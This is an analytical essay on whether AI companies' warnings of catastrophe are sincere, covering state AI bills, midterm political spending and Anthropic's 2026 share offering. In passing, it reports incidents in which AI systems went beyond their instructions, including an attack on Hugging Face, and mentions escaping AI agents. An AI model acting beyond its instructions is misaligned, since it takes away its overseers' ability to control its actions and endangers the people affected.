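Suppose complying with a safety rule costs any company 8. A company that believes the risk is high values the reduction in danger at 10. If the rule also burdens smaller rivals, it is worth 9 to an established company because the company can expect to take some of their customers.

| Company | Rule that burdens small rivals too | Rule that exempts small rivals |
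|---|---|---|
| Established, believes the risk is high | −8 + 9 + 10 = +11 | −8 + 10 = +2 |
| Established, doesn't believe it, wants protection | −8 + 9 = +1 | −8 |
| Doesn't believe it, has no smaller rivals to hold back | −8 | −8 |

An established company may ask for a rule that burdens small rivals whether or not it believes its own warnings, so the request does not show which is true. If the rule exempts small rivals, only a company that believes its warnings still wants it. The text of the rule a company supports is therefore better evidence of belief than its support for "regulation" in general.

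Asking for a rule also has a lower expected cost when the rule is unlikely to pass. If a rule would cost a company 8 but has a 1% chance of passing, the expected cost of asking for it is 0.08. Daily Sabah describes two such requests from mid-2026. Anthropic proposed a global system for temporarily suspending frontier development, on condition that no competitor used the pause to get ahead. Few people think such a system is achievable soon. OpenAI, which has called since 2023 for an international authority like the one that inspects nuclear facilities, suggested a multilateral body that could slow development "if necessary". A company with no fear of catastrophe could have made either proposal safely. Supporting a state bill that a governor may sign within weeks is riskier for such a company.

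### The capture argument

David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's top AI adviser, has accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering". According to Daily Sabah, he argues that the company wants government regulation to sideline competitors, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun has argued much the same. This is a charge of *regulatory capture*, in which an industry, or part of one, shapes regulation to its own advantage.

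Economists had made the general argument long before. George Stigler wrote in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries typically acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Bruce Yandle's 1983 article *Bootleggers and Baptists* explained why such rules often come with a moral argument. Laws that close liquor shops on Sundays please Baptists, who disapprove of drinking, and bootleggers, who then have the Sunday trade to themselves. The Baptists argue for the law in public, and a politician who votes for it can cite them while helping the bootleggers.

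Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, applied Yandle's story to AI in his essay *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). He cast chief executives who call for rules as the bootleggers, who hope for a cartel that the government would protect from start-ups and freely available models.

The argument is strongest if we assume the companies are sincere. An AI company can be Baptist and bootlegger at once, and its leaders need not notice which motive is driving them. Safety regulation would still favour these companies in several ways. Compliance has fixed costs. If safety reports and the staff to write them cost $5 million a year, that is 0.05% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion and 10% for one that takes in $50 million. Legislators also tend to borrow from what the leading companies already do, so latecomers have more to change. Regulators then need technical advice, and the leading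 companies employ many of the people who can give it. The threat of extinction is also an unusually good argument for high barriers to entry, because few politicians want to defend competition when human survival is said to be at stake.

If all this holds, B is large and a non-believer would warn too. We then couldn't infer belief from a call for regulation, but the argument wouldn't show that the belief is absent. The accusers also have an interest in the matter, though that doesn't make their charge false. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* describes Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz as among the largest investors in AI companies.

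Another version of the charge is that the warnings keep regulation away. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) compares AI companies with tobacco companies, which answered evidence of harm by asking for more research. AI companies, he argues, instead draw attention to future harm so that discrimination, deepfakes and other present problems look small. He writes that legislators negotiating the EU's AI Act in 2023 were dealing with these present problems when the talk of extinction began. That September the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the wording of the extinction statement and praised the voluntary rules that American companies had designed. A few months later, he writes, she pushed to weaken much of the Act.

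If he is right, C is negative, because warning saves a company from rules it would otherwise face. But his evidence is mostly a sequence of events. He sees duplicity in the executives who called for a moratorium in March 2023 and then ignored it, but Altman, Amodei and Hassabis did not sign that letter. The final Act also fits his account poorly. It keeps many rules on present harms and adds duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Those duties fall on the companies that issued the warnings. He may still be right that extinction took up attention that other subjects deserved. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging app Signal, makes a similar complaint and points to job losses, surveillance and concentrated power, but neither complaint is evidence of what the executives believed.

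### What the bills asked of their supporters

California's SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, was the first serious test. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 operations to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire outside auditors, and the state's attorney general could have sued them. The bill would not have directly covered a start-up that could not spend $100 million on one training run.

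These exemptions are evidence against the claim that the law was meant to crush start-ups. Opponents argued that the law would still harm start-ups indirectly, because a large developer that might have to pay for what strangers did with its model would stop releasing models openly, and start-ups build on those models. In their view, the exemptions would not prevent this harm.

Anthropic first asked for changes, including limits on the state's power to act before any harm had occurred. After legislators amended the bill, Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom in August 2024 that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, but he did not endorse it. OpenAI opposed the bill and said the federal government should set the rules. Newsom vetoed it that September.

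OpenAI opposed the bill 15 months after Altman signed the extinction statement. This doesn't show that he signed in bad faith, because a person can fear extinction and still think a particular state bill is a poor remedy. But it makes it hard to argue that OpenAI's warnings were costly signals because they invited regulation. Anthropic's conduct is more ambiguous. It accepted a bill that would have burdened it, after bargaining to reduce the burden. A careful company that believed its own warnings would bargain, and so would one protecting its interests.

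A year later Anthropic fully endorsed Wiener's next bill, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risks, report on new models before release, tell the state about serious safety incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、米カリフォルニア州のAI規制法案「SB 53」を支持* (2025) explains that the bill relied on disclosure, left out the technical mandates, and covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations while exempting start-ups and small companies. The version Newsom signed that September reserves its heaviest duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

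SB 53 doesn't fit the simple capture argument well. The firms that Sacks says Anthropic wants to sideline mostly don't have to comply with it, but companies as large as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do.

The endorsement is still weak evidence of belief, because it cost so little. Mynavi News notes that the bill wrote into law what many frontier companies already did. Anthropic had published a safety policy and system cards, and Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had similar practices. A violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company above the $500 million line. In the table, the sponsor's cost would fall from 8 to nearly zero. An established company that did not fear catastrophe could then endorse the bill for good publicity, or to make a large rival with weaker safety practices catch up.

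Anthropic also asked for more than the bill contained. It wanted developers to disclose more about their tests and regulators to have the power to update the rules, and it thought the computing threshold might miss some powerful models. Someone worried about catastrophe would want all of that. A critic could reply that a lower threshold would eventually cover smaller firms, which would give the capture argument some support. Whether it did would depend on whether Anthropic wanted to keep the exemption for small companies under a lower threshold.

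California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, took a different approach that could better serve companies' own interests. In its original form, private bodies approved by the attorney general would certify AI systems, and certification would give a developer a defence against some lawsuits over injuries. Support for such a bill would be little evidence that a company fears catastrophe, because a company without such fears would also benefit from protection against lawsuits.

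New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is closer to SB 53 but gives large developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. Anthropic and OpenAI both spoke favourably of it while asking for a federal law. The state was about to have a law anyway, so neither gave up much by supporting it. Later events in the congressional race of the act's author, Alex Bores, are more revealing.

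#### Federal rules and the states

Almost everyone in this dispute says they prefer a federal law. The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law* quotes Anthropic as saying that frontier safety is "best addressed at the federal level instead of a patchwork of state regulations". Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* reports that Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict AI rules, supports candidates who object to the same patchwork. The Trump administration also wants a single federal framework. So we can infer almost nothing about what a company believes from its stated preference for federal law.

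The disagreement is about what the states may do in the meantime. Under *pre-emption*, a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Developers could then face strict standards everywhere or very little regulation, depending on what standards Congress sets. A group that wants few rules can therefore publicly support a national framework and still be content if Congress never sets the standards. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, has pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, which makes blocking it far easier than passing it.

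Anthropic backed SB 53, saying that AI advances "won't wait for consensus in Washington". Unlike companies whose preference for federal law leaves them under no law, it accepted a state law when there was no federal one. But its support doesn't show that it believes its own warnings, because a company that didn't believe them could also back SB 53 if it found the law easy to comply with.

### Money on both sides of the midterms

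Campaign money is harder to dismiss than an endorsement, because the donor can't get it back. Two networks of political funds spent heavily on the 2026 congressional elections. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives their totals after election day, and the fundraising figures come from Scripps News and Fox News.

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
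|---|---|---|
| Aim | Stricter oversight of AI | Light federal rules, no patchwork of state laws |
| Main named donors | Anthropic, which gave half of the money raised | Andreessen, Horowitz, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman |
| Raised | $80 million before the final months of the campaign | More than $125 million in 2025 |
| Spent on the midterms | More than $63 million | At least $54 million |
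| Candidates for Congress elected | 10 of 17 | 41 of 48 |

The success rates are not comparable, because Leading the Future supported many candidates in safe seats, some with hardly any record on AI. The groups fought most directly over Bores in the June Democratic primary in Manhattan. Leading the Future's side spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him, and he lost.

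Anthropic's half is about $40 million. This is a sunk cost, but it is only 0.002% of the $2 trillion at which a share offering could value the company. A company that didn't believe its own warnings might spend that much if it expected the resulting laws to hurt rivals, or if the spending helped it recruit.

With Anthropic's money, Public First helped elect Wiener, whose bills exempted small developers, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law. That law concerns discrimination by automated systems in matters such as hiring and lending, the kind of present harm that Kayser-Bril thinks the extinction story pushes aside. Public First also supported Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, who promised to regulate chatbots. The support for Rutinel and Foushee is some evidence that Anthropic was not trying to distract legislators from such subjects.

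OpenAI's record is more mixed. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) puts the political giving of Brockman and his wife at $50 million, mostly to Republican campaigns. He had given Leading the Future $25 million and planned to give another $25 million, but NDTV Profit reports that he backed out after the Bores race, when many OpenAI employees objected. This was his own money, so it is stronger evidence about him than about the company. Still, OpenAI was proposing a body that could slow frontier development while its president paid for a campaign against Bores, who wrote a much milder law. Either Brockman and the company wanted different things, or OpenAI never meant its proposal to lead to rules like New York's.

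The contest also counts against one version of the capture argument, in which the whole industry uses warnings to bring about regulation that keeps out new competitors. If that were so, the large companies and their investors should have been on the same side, but they spent more than $110 million working against each other. The spending is consistent with another version, in which Anthropic uses regulation against its largest competitors, because Brockman and Andreessen would then have good reason to resist. But Anthropic would have the same duties as those competitors, so it would gain an advantage only by being better prepared to comply.

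Political spending also achieved less than the donors hoped. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won Florida's governorship, but he came out in favour of state AI regulation. A company that pays for favourable rules may likewise not get them, which lowers the gain it can expect from warning.

### What Anthropic's positions have cost it in Washington

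Anthropic told investors in the prospectus for its share offering, made public on 26 October 2026, that its dealings with policymakers and its public statements on AI rules and safety might bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). The possible consequences include investigations, selective use of the rules, and worse treatment in government contracts or staff visa decisions. The prospectus doesn't name President Trump. Anthropic adds that it has backed political groups and spoken out on AI policy, and expects to continue.

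Lawyers write such passages partly to protect a company from its own shareholders, and they list remote dangers along with likely ones. The passage is therefore weak evidence of how probable the backlash is, but better evidence of what Anthropic expects. When Anthropic issues a warning after October 2026, it has already acknowledged in writing that doing so may hurt it politically. Such a warning deserves a little more weight for that reason, unless Anthropic also expects to gain more from it than it loses.

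The filing also describes regulation as a danger to the business. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes its statement that a serious incident at any frontier developer could bring "sweeping regulatory responses". A company can consistently campaign for one kind of regulation and fear another, but it can't choose which kind its warnings will produce.

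Suppose a warning has a 20% chance of producing a rule that is worth 5 to the company and a 5% chance of producing one that costs it 40. The favorable rule adds 1 to the warning's expected value and the harsh rule subtracts 2, so the warning has an expected cost of 1. If the chance of the harsh rule is only 1%, that rule subtracts 0.4 and the warning has an expected gain of 0.6. Whether regulation counts as a cost (C) or a benefit (B) can therefore depend on how well the company thinks it can steer legislators.

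#### Costs that came from other disputes

The most expensive conflict so far was over military use of AI, not catastrophe warnings. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) traces it to Anthropic's refusal to let the military use its models for any lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, Trump said he had ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. The Pentagon also labelled the company a "supply-chain risk". Anthropic sued, and in August a federal district court largely agreed with the company, finding that the government had retaliated against it and violated its First Amendment rights. In September, a divided appeals panel upheld the label, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

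The First Amendment ruling shows that speech was part of the dispute, but the limits at issue concerned what people may do with today's models. A company could refuse or agree to help with mass surveillance whatever it believed about the risk of extinction. Counting the lost federal business as a result of catastrophe warnings would therefore exaggerate what the warnings have cost.

Other grievances overlap with the warnings to varying degrees. Emarat Al Youm's *أنثروبيك" تحذر المستثمرين من استهداف إدارة ترامب لها قُبيل أضخم اكتتاب عام* (2026), an Arabic account of reporting by Axios, describes a breakdown in talks between Anthropic and the administration over AI risks in the summer of 2026. The Commerce Department then imposed export controls that in effect cut off customers' access to Anthropic's services for weeks. Officials also complained that the company was not transparent and reported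 AI incidents late. They were objecting that Anthropic had said too little about danger, so this complaint hardly counts as a penalty for its warnings.

That leaves hostility to the warnings themselves. Trump's allies single out Amodei as a leader of what they call "AI doomerism". Trump attacked him in a social media post in September, calling him a "perfect little angel". ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) notes that the president called warnings about AI's dangers a "HOAX" the same month. The harm from this hostility is real but hard to measure, because nobody outside the government can say whether the export controls would have been milder if Amodei had kept quiet about extinction.

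OpenAI's Altman has also warned of extinction, and he agreed with Amodei in September that frontier development needs pacing, yet the administration has not imposed the same penalties on OpenAI. So warnings alone can't explain the treatment of Anthropic. The two companies also differ over military use and in whom they fund, and Amodei has warned more persistently than Altman. Any of these differences could explain why the administration has treated the companies differently.

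#### The FTC inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, is a less selective threat. It confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. The inquiry covers unfair or deceptive acts and possible harm to consumers, according to ABC News. The FTC has since sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, citing a source who spoke to Axios, reports that the subpoenas seek documents on security incidents and safeguards, along with some marketing materials and content about privacy policies. It also reports that the agency plans to question top executives.

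The FTC confirmed its inquiry less than three weeks after Amodei's September essay, but the inquiry had already been going on for months, according to an Associated Press account cited by Keith (2026) in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*. The dates therefore don't support treating it as a consequence of the essay. Keith mentions the inquiry alongside incidents in which AI systems went beyond their instructions, including the attack on Hugging Face. When the FTC confirmed the inquiry, it had not said whether it had found any violation. The agency was also already investigating OpenAI in 2023, when Altman complained about Toner's paper.

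The inquiry's interest in marketing materials suggests that statements about a product's safety could be used against a company. After an incident, a promise that the product is safe is easier to attack as deceptive than a warning that it might be catastrophic, which at least did not hide the danger from customers. If the inquiry focuses on deceptive claims, companies will face more punishment for reassuring customers than for warning them, and a cautious company would have another reason to warn.

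#### After the elections

How much a warning hurts a company also depends on who governs. Democrats won a majority in the House in November 2026, and NDTV Profit cites an exit poll in which two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, told the outlet that members of Congress would now fear voters on this issue more than they feared the industry's money. Such a Congress may be friendlier to a company known for demanding safeguards, which would add to B.

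But voters who distrust AI may want more than disclosure rules for frontier developers. Forty-three cities voted to restrict data centres, which Anthropic and its competitors all need. NDTV Profit links the public mood to data centre construction and a series of AI-enabled hacks, so the warnings are at most one cause among several. Some politicians have still used the warnings against the people who issued them. In his victory speech, the Georgia senator Jon Ossoff spoke of tech leaders who "build bunkers" while warning that their own creation could cause human extinction. Senator Ed Markey promised technology executives a large number of subpoenas.

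## Whether talk of danger costs customers and investors

AI companies might lose business by talking about extinction, as a carmaker could expect to if its chief executive said that its next model might kill every driver. Any such loss is part of C, the cost of warning. Many critics think the talk brings in money instead, which would put it in B.

### How danger might sell a product

*AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) makes the mildest version of this argument. Michael Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, accepts that the risks may be real and thinks a warning can be both alarmist and an advertisement. He argues that companies with record valuations need to be selling the most powerful technology ever made, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a machine that could end the species. A system able to do that, he writes, "can surely handle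 some work emails on your behalf". He counts the warnings of Coxon and Amodei as part of the pitch, "intentional or not".

Marx argues in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (2026) that stories of escaping AI agents generate press and impress potential investors. Richard Seymour similarly argues in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that when insiders talk about extinction, they mean that their own work matters more than anything else and deserves unprecedented investment.

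The argument that warnings of danger attract customers and investors assumes that danger implies power and that power implies value. The first inference is reasonable for extinction warnings, because only a very capable system could kill everyone. But that system is usually a future one. Hubinger considers the risk from present models low, so his warning gives a customer little information about the version of Claude she can buy today. It is more informative to an investor, who pays for what the company will sell in later years. The inference from power to value is weaker, because catastrophe warnings are mostly about systems that ignore instructions, and an employer would pay much less for a brilliant worker who ignored instructions than for one who followed them.

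Danger could also bring in money more directly. Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (2026), published two days after Coxon resigned, explains that if AI is a serious threat, spending on it will stop being optional for companies and governments, because they will need AI to defend themselves. Mandeep Singh, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, welcomed the attention that the warnings attracted. "That's what you want when you are doing an IPO roadshow", he said, meaning the meetings at which a company pitches its first public sale of shares. This need to buy AI is plausible for hacking, because a bank can use AI to find flaws in its software before attackers do, but much less plausible for extinction, which a bank can't prevent by buying AI.

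#### What the persuasion research supports

Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson calls fear "the ultimate sales pitch" in her Straits Times article *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*. She cites studies going back to the 1940s which found that speakers can persuade more people by acknowledging the weaknesses in their own case, especially if the listeners are educated or sceptical.

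The classic study of this kind is *Experiments on Mass Communication* (1949), by Carl Hovland, Arthur Lumsdaine and Fred Sheffield. American soldiers heard a talk arguing that the war with Japan would last at least two more years. One version gave only the arguments for that view, while the other also mentioned arguments against it. Overall, the two versions worked about equally well. The two-sided version did better with soldiers who initially disagreed and with those who had finished high school, and the one-sided version did better with soldiers who already agreed.

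This supports Olson's point about sceptical and educated listeners, who probably include many investors and business buyers. It doesn't show that frightening people helps sell a product. The speaker in the experiment conceded points against his own conclusion, but an executive who says his product could overpower humanity isn't conceding anything that would make it seem less powerful. He does concede that his company can't yet make it safe, which may make him seem honest, but the wartime study didn't test whether people will buy a product from someone who admits that.

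#### Whether distant dangers hide present ones

Part of the case that warnings are good for business is that distant dangers take attention away from present ones, a complaint Kayser-Bril also makes about regulation. Fast Company Middle East's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’* recounts that when Hinton left Google in 2023, Whittaker thought his alarm distracted people from the corporations that control AI. OODA Loop quotes her saying "Ghost stories are contagious" and adding that people find it exciting to be afraid. The linguist Emily Bender, quoted in Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), thinks the companies are telling people to look elsewhere while damaging the environment and exploiting workers.

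If the warnings are meant to distract, they haven't worked very well on the general public. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety, found that people rank existential risk lowest among their possible concerns about AI, below job losses and the effect on human relationships, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The foundation presumably hoped for a different result, which makes the finding more believable. But the finding predates the warnings of September 2026, and legislators may be easier to distract than the public.

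In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of AI hype, makes the same complaint about a different group, campaigners who wanted to slow AI down. He argues that by insisting world-changing AI was imminent, they gave the companies "essentially free publicity" and helped convince the White House that language models were critical to the nation's survival. If he is right, a warning can enrich AI companies whatever its author intended, so a company's gain from a warning is poor evidence of why its leaders gave it.

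### Why a warning could still be bad marketing

Kantrowitz, writing in Big Technology, disagrees with the critics. He grants that talk of killing everyone might make a product sound too powerful to go without, but argues that good marketing doesn't lead to calls to halt the business. He writes that the warnings are "a massive failure" if the companies meant them as marketing. AI companies must grow quickly to justify their valuations, and politicians who want to stop data centre construction can now quote the companies' own researchers.

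Anthropic has a lot to lose if he is right. According to The Tech Portal, it has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. If local opposition to data centres raised the cost of that capacity by 1%, and suppliers passed the increase on, Anthropic would pay about $9 billion more.

Both sides could be right, because the company that issues a warning may get the gain while all AI companies share the cost. Suppose one of five AI companies issues a warning and gains 3 from impressed customers and investors. The warning also alarms the public, which slows the building of data centres and costs each of the five companies 2. The company that issued the warning ends up 1 ahead, but the industry as a whole ends up 7 behind. Kantrowitz's argument shows that warnings are bad for AI companies as a group,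 but a single company could still profit from issuing one.

His argument works better for employees' warnings than for chief executives'. Coxon had resigned and Hubinger was giving a personal view, so neither was carrying out a marketing plan. But Amodei wrote his essay as the head of a company that was about to sell shares.

### What customers did

Amodei has warned persistently, yet Anthropic's sales figures show no sign that this has driven customers away. Its revenue grew from $386 million in 2024 to $4.58 billion in 2025, and reached $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026 alone, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*. The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* reports that the number of customers bringing in at least $100,000 a year rose from just over 1,500 to 11,900 in the nine months to the end of September 2026.

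Anthropic's annualised run rate, which is roughly a recent month's revenue multiplied by 12, was $47 billion in May, according to Fortune (2026), $71 billion at the end of September and $81 billion at the end of October. It rose by about $6 billion a month between May and September, and by $10 billion in October, the first full month after Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay in September.

So there was no visible loss of business, although a modest one could be hard to see. Demand for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, was rising fast enough to hide some departures, and a large customer with a contract can't leave within weeks. The figures also don't show that the warnings attracted anyone, since programmers who like Claude Code have a good reason to pay for it regardless of the warnings.

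Even customers who believe a catastrophe warning have little reason to cancel or switch developers. If a law firm that uses Claude to check contracts cancels, the chance of a catastrophe stays practically the same, and competing firms go on using AI. Switching doesn't help either, since the warnings cover the whole industry. The firm would react very differently to news that Claude invents clauses, because that would make Claude worse at checking contracts. An extinction warning may therefore cost a developer almost no revenue from business customers, even if they find it convincing. A developer that didn't believe its own warning but understood this would not expect to lose many of them by issuing it.

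The companies' advertising suggests what they think ordinary consumers want to hear. Serazio studied more than 70 recent television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and empowerment for entrepreneurs. In some he describes, AI organises a book club, writes a child's fan letter or helps with a eulogy. If talk of extinction sold subscriptions to the public, one would expect at least a hint of it in the advertisements. But when executives talk about catastrophe, they may have in mind investors and large clients, who don't base their decisions on such commercials.

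A randomised experiment could show more than sales figures can. Researchers would show buyers the same product, include the company's warning for half of them, and compare what the two groups would pay. They would need to ask about trust separately, because a warning could make buyers think the company more honest but lower their confidence in the product. If the two effects cancelled out, sales would not change even though buyers' opinions had.

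### Public anger and the data centres

Americans have turned against data centres, which is the kind of harm to the business that Kantrowitz had in mind. Lichtenberg cites a Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 64% of respondents said building data centres rapidly is not a good thing. In polls by Gallup and by the Economist and YouGov, at least 71% opposed having one in their area, which makes data centres less popular than nuclear plants. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth roughly $130 billion, in the first quarter of 2026. Over the summer the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, a Republican and a Democrat who had both welcomed the industry, moved to pause or restrict construction.

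Most of this backlash came before Coxon posted anything. Three organisations that track opinion on data centres found that it shifted in February and March 2026 from an even three-way split to a majority against. The September warnings came half a year later, so they can't have started the backlash. Money worries explain a good part of it, since 77% of the people in the Reuters/Ipsos survey were concerned about higher electricity rates, which voters can object to without having any view on superintelligence.

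The September warnings may still have made things worse for the companies. Within about 48 hours of Coxon's thread, Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders was working on legislation to pause AI development. When dozens of cities voted in November to restrict data centres, some voters may have been worried about extinction as well as their electricity bills. The polls Lichtenberg cites don't separate the two motives, because their questions were about construction and electricity.

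Companies' warnings about job losses probably hurt them more with the public than their warnings about extinction. In January 2026, Olson writes, Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. People rank job losses above extinction as a concern, and opinion turned against data centres in the two months after he spoke, though the timing alone doesn't show that his warning was the cause. Investors may see the same forecast as good news. Asianet Newsable's *ANT Stock Slips Below IPO Price In Premarket* describes a note in which the investment bank Canaccord expects AI companies to expand beyond software budgets into what employers now spend on labour.

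### The sale of Anthropic's shares

Investors could react to the warnings in November 2026, when Anthropic became the first of the leading AI developers to sell shares to the public. Its prospectus, available since 26 October, listed "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" among the dangers of advanced AI, as *Anthropic lists ‘existential risks to humanity’ as one of its risk factors* in Tom's Hardware reports. On 10 November the company said it expected to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. Eight days later it sold about 980 million at $83.

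Anthropic's initial public offering was the largest on record. It raised $81.3 billion, about 26% more than the company would have raised by selling the planned number of shares at the top of the price range. Investors asked for several times the number of shares on offer, despite public hostility to AI, the prospect of tougher regulation from a Democratic Congress and worries about a bubble, according to WFTV's *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation*.

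Kantrowitz had written that the September warnings could dent the momentum of the companies' share sales. Anthropic's sale still had plenty of momentum, but it doesn't show what investors would have paid if nobody at the company had ever mentioned extinction. The known facts are consistent with the warnings having either lowered or raised the price. If they lowered it by 10%, the shares would otherwise have sold for about $92, and Anthropic gave up nearly $9 billion on the shares it sold itself. The shares would have sold for about $75, inside the original price range, if the warnings instead raised the price by 10%.

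It is hard to tell from an earlier benchmark whether the warnings lowered Anthropic's value. On 6 September, two days before Coxon resigned, traders on the betting site Polymarket gave the company about a 60% chance of being worth at least $2 trillion on its first day of trading, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026). At $83 a share it was worth about $1.5 trillion, counting all the shares it might still have to issue. Expectations fell in those ten weeks, and the warnings are one possible cause. But shares in chipmakers and cloud companies also fell during the autumn as investors worried about valuations and the cost of infrastructure, and Nvidia's chief executive abruptly left his post.

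#### The first days of trading

| Date in November 2026 | Anthropic's shares | Wider market |
|---|---|---|
| 18 (Wednesday) | Sold at $83 | |
| 19 (Thursday) | Opened at $111.50, closed at $97.17 | Main US indexes at seven-month lows |
| 20 (Friday) | Fell 8.5% | S&P 500 ended the week in a correction |
| 23 (Monday) | Closed at $87.64 | Nasdaq's best day since April 2025 |
| 24 (Tuesday) | Closed at $81.91 | Nasdaq fell 1.5% |

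Anthropic's shares gained 17% on their first day (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above their IPO price*) but had lost that gain by the following Tuesday. Business Standard's *Anthropic stock slides 8.5%, but is its AI risk warning the reason?* considers whether the warning in the prospectus was to blame. That is unlikely, because investors had been able to read the prospectus for more than three weeks before they paid $83.

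The investors and analysts quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic Had the Biggest IPO Ever. The Trade Is Already Unraveling* gave more ordinary explanations for the fall in Anthropic's shares: the sell-off in technology shares, the large number of new shares the market had to absorb, and the way the banks had distributed them. The last two would also explain why Anthropic's shares fell on the Monday, when most AI companies' shares rose.

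Business Standard concludes that the warning costs nothing at the time of a listing, because shareholders profit if the company does well, and its founder can say he stayed true to his principles if the results disappoint. The article compares the warning with Google's 2004 promise not to be evil. The conclusion seems right for a sentence in a prospectus, which investors expect to be full of warnings. It is less convincing for the company's other statements, since a principle that leads the government to impose export controls can be expensive.

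Even the share price on a given day is weaker evidence of investors' opinions than it seems, because index funds buy shares in any company on their list, whatever its executives say about extinction. *Anthropic breaks below $83 IPO price as debut rally unravels* (2026) cites an estimate that such funds could buy up to 30% of the offered shares by the end of the year.

#### How to test a warning against a share price

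Economists use an *event study* to measure how an announcement affected a share price. They estimate how the share normally moves with the market, subtract that expected movement from the share's actual change on the day of the announcement, and treat the remainder as the effect of the news. On 24 November, for example, Anthropic's shares fell 6.5% and the Nasdaq fell 1.5%. If the shares normally moved twice as much as the Nasdaq, the market would account for 3 points of the fall, leaving 3.5 unexplained.

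The factor of two is invented, because four days of trading are too few to estimate it properly. The method also works only for companies with listed shares. Anthropic had none until 19 November 2026, so the method can't measure how the extinction statement, the September essay or the prospectus affected it. OpenAI had still not listed by then. Altman said OpenAI had postponed its offering to address safety concerns, according to Business Today. That delay resulted from having unsafe systems, and OpenAI might have had to postpone even if Altman had never warned anybody.

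In principle, researchers will be able to test how future warnings affect share prices, but small effects will be hard to detect. A 2% effect would be indistinguishable from daily movements of 6% or 8%, yet at a valuation of $1.5 trillion it would amount to $30 billion, several hundred times what Anthropic gave to political groups for the midterms.

### Why a share price may leave extinction out

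Axios asked Naveen Sarma, an analyst at the ratings firm S&P, whether investors care about an AI apocalypse, and he answered, "No." He said that they weren't looking at whether a company might end civilisation, and that the question didn't necessarily come up in meetings. This may reflect disbelief, though investors who took the danger seriously could behave in much the same way.

Suppose that a share will be worth $105 in a year if humanity survives, and that a bank deposit of $100 will also grow to $105. With no risk of extinction, the share is worth $100 today. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that everyone dies during the year. The expected value of both the share and the deposit falls to $94.50, because neither is worth anything if everyone is dead. The risk reduces both values equally, so the investor has no more reason than before to prefer the deposit, and the share still sells for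 $100.

A disaster that people survive can lower the share price. Suppose there is a 5% chance of an accident that leaves the deposit safe but cuts the share's value to $5. The share's expected value in a year is then $100 instead of $105, so investors will pay only about $95 for it today. In this example, a 5% chance of an accident lowers the price by nearly 5%, while a 10% chance of extinction doesn't lower it.

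Mark Malek, chief investment officer at Siebert, told Axios that he worries far less about AI ending humanity than about operational or security failures. He gave the example of CrowdStrike, a security company that lost a good part of its market value after it released a faulty software update. Some investors also fear that talk of doom could prompt the White House to take a stake in the AI company they have invested in, which would dilute their own. In either case, investors would still be alive to bear the loss, as they would not be if AI ended humanity.

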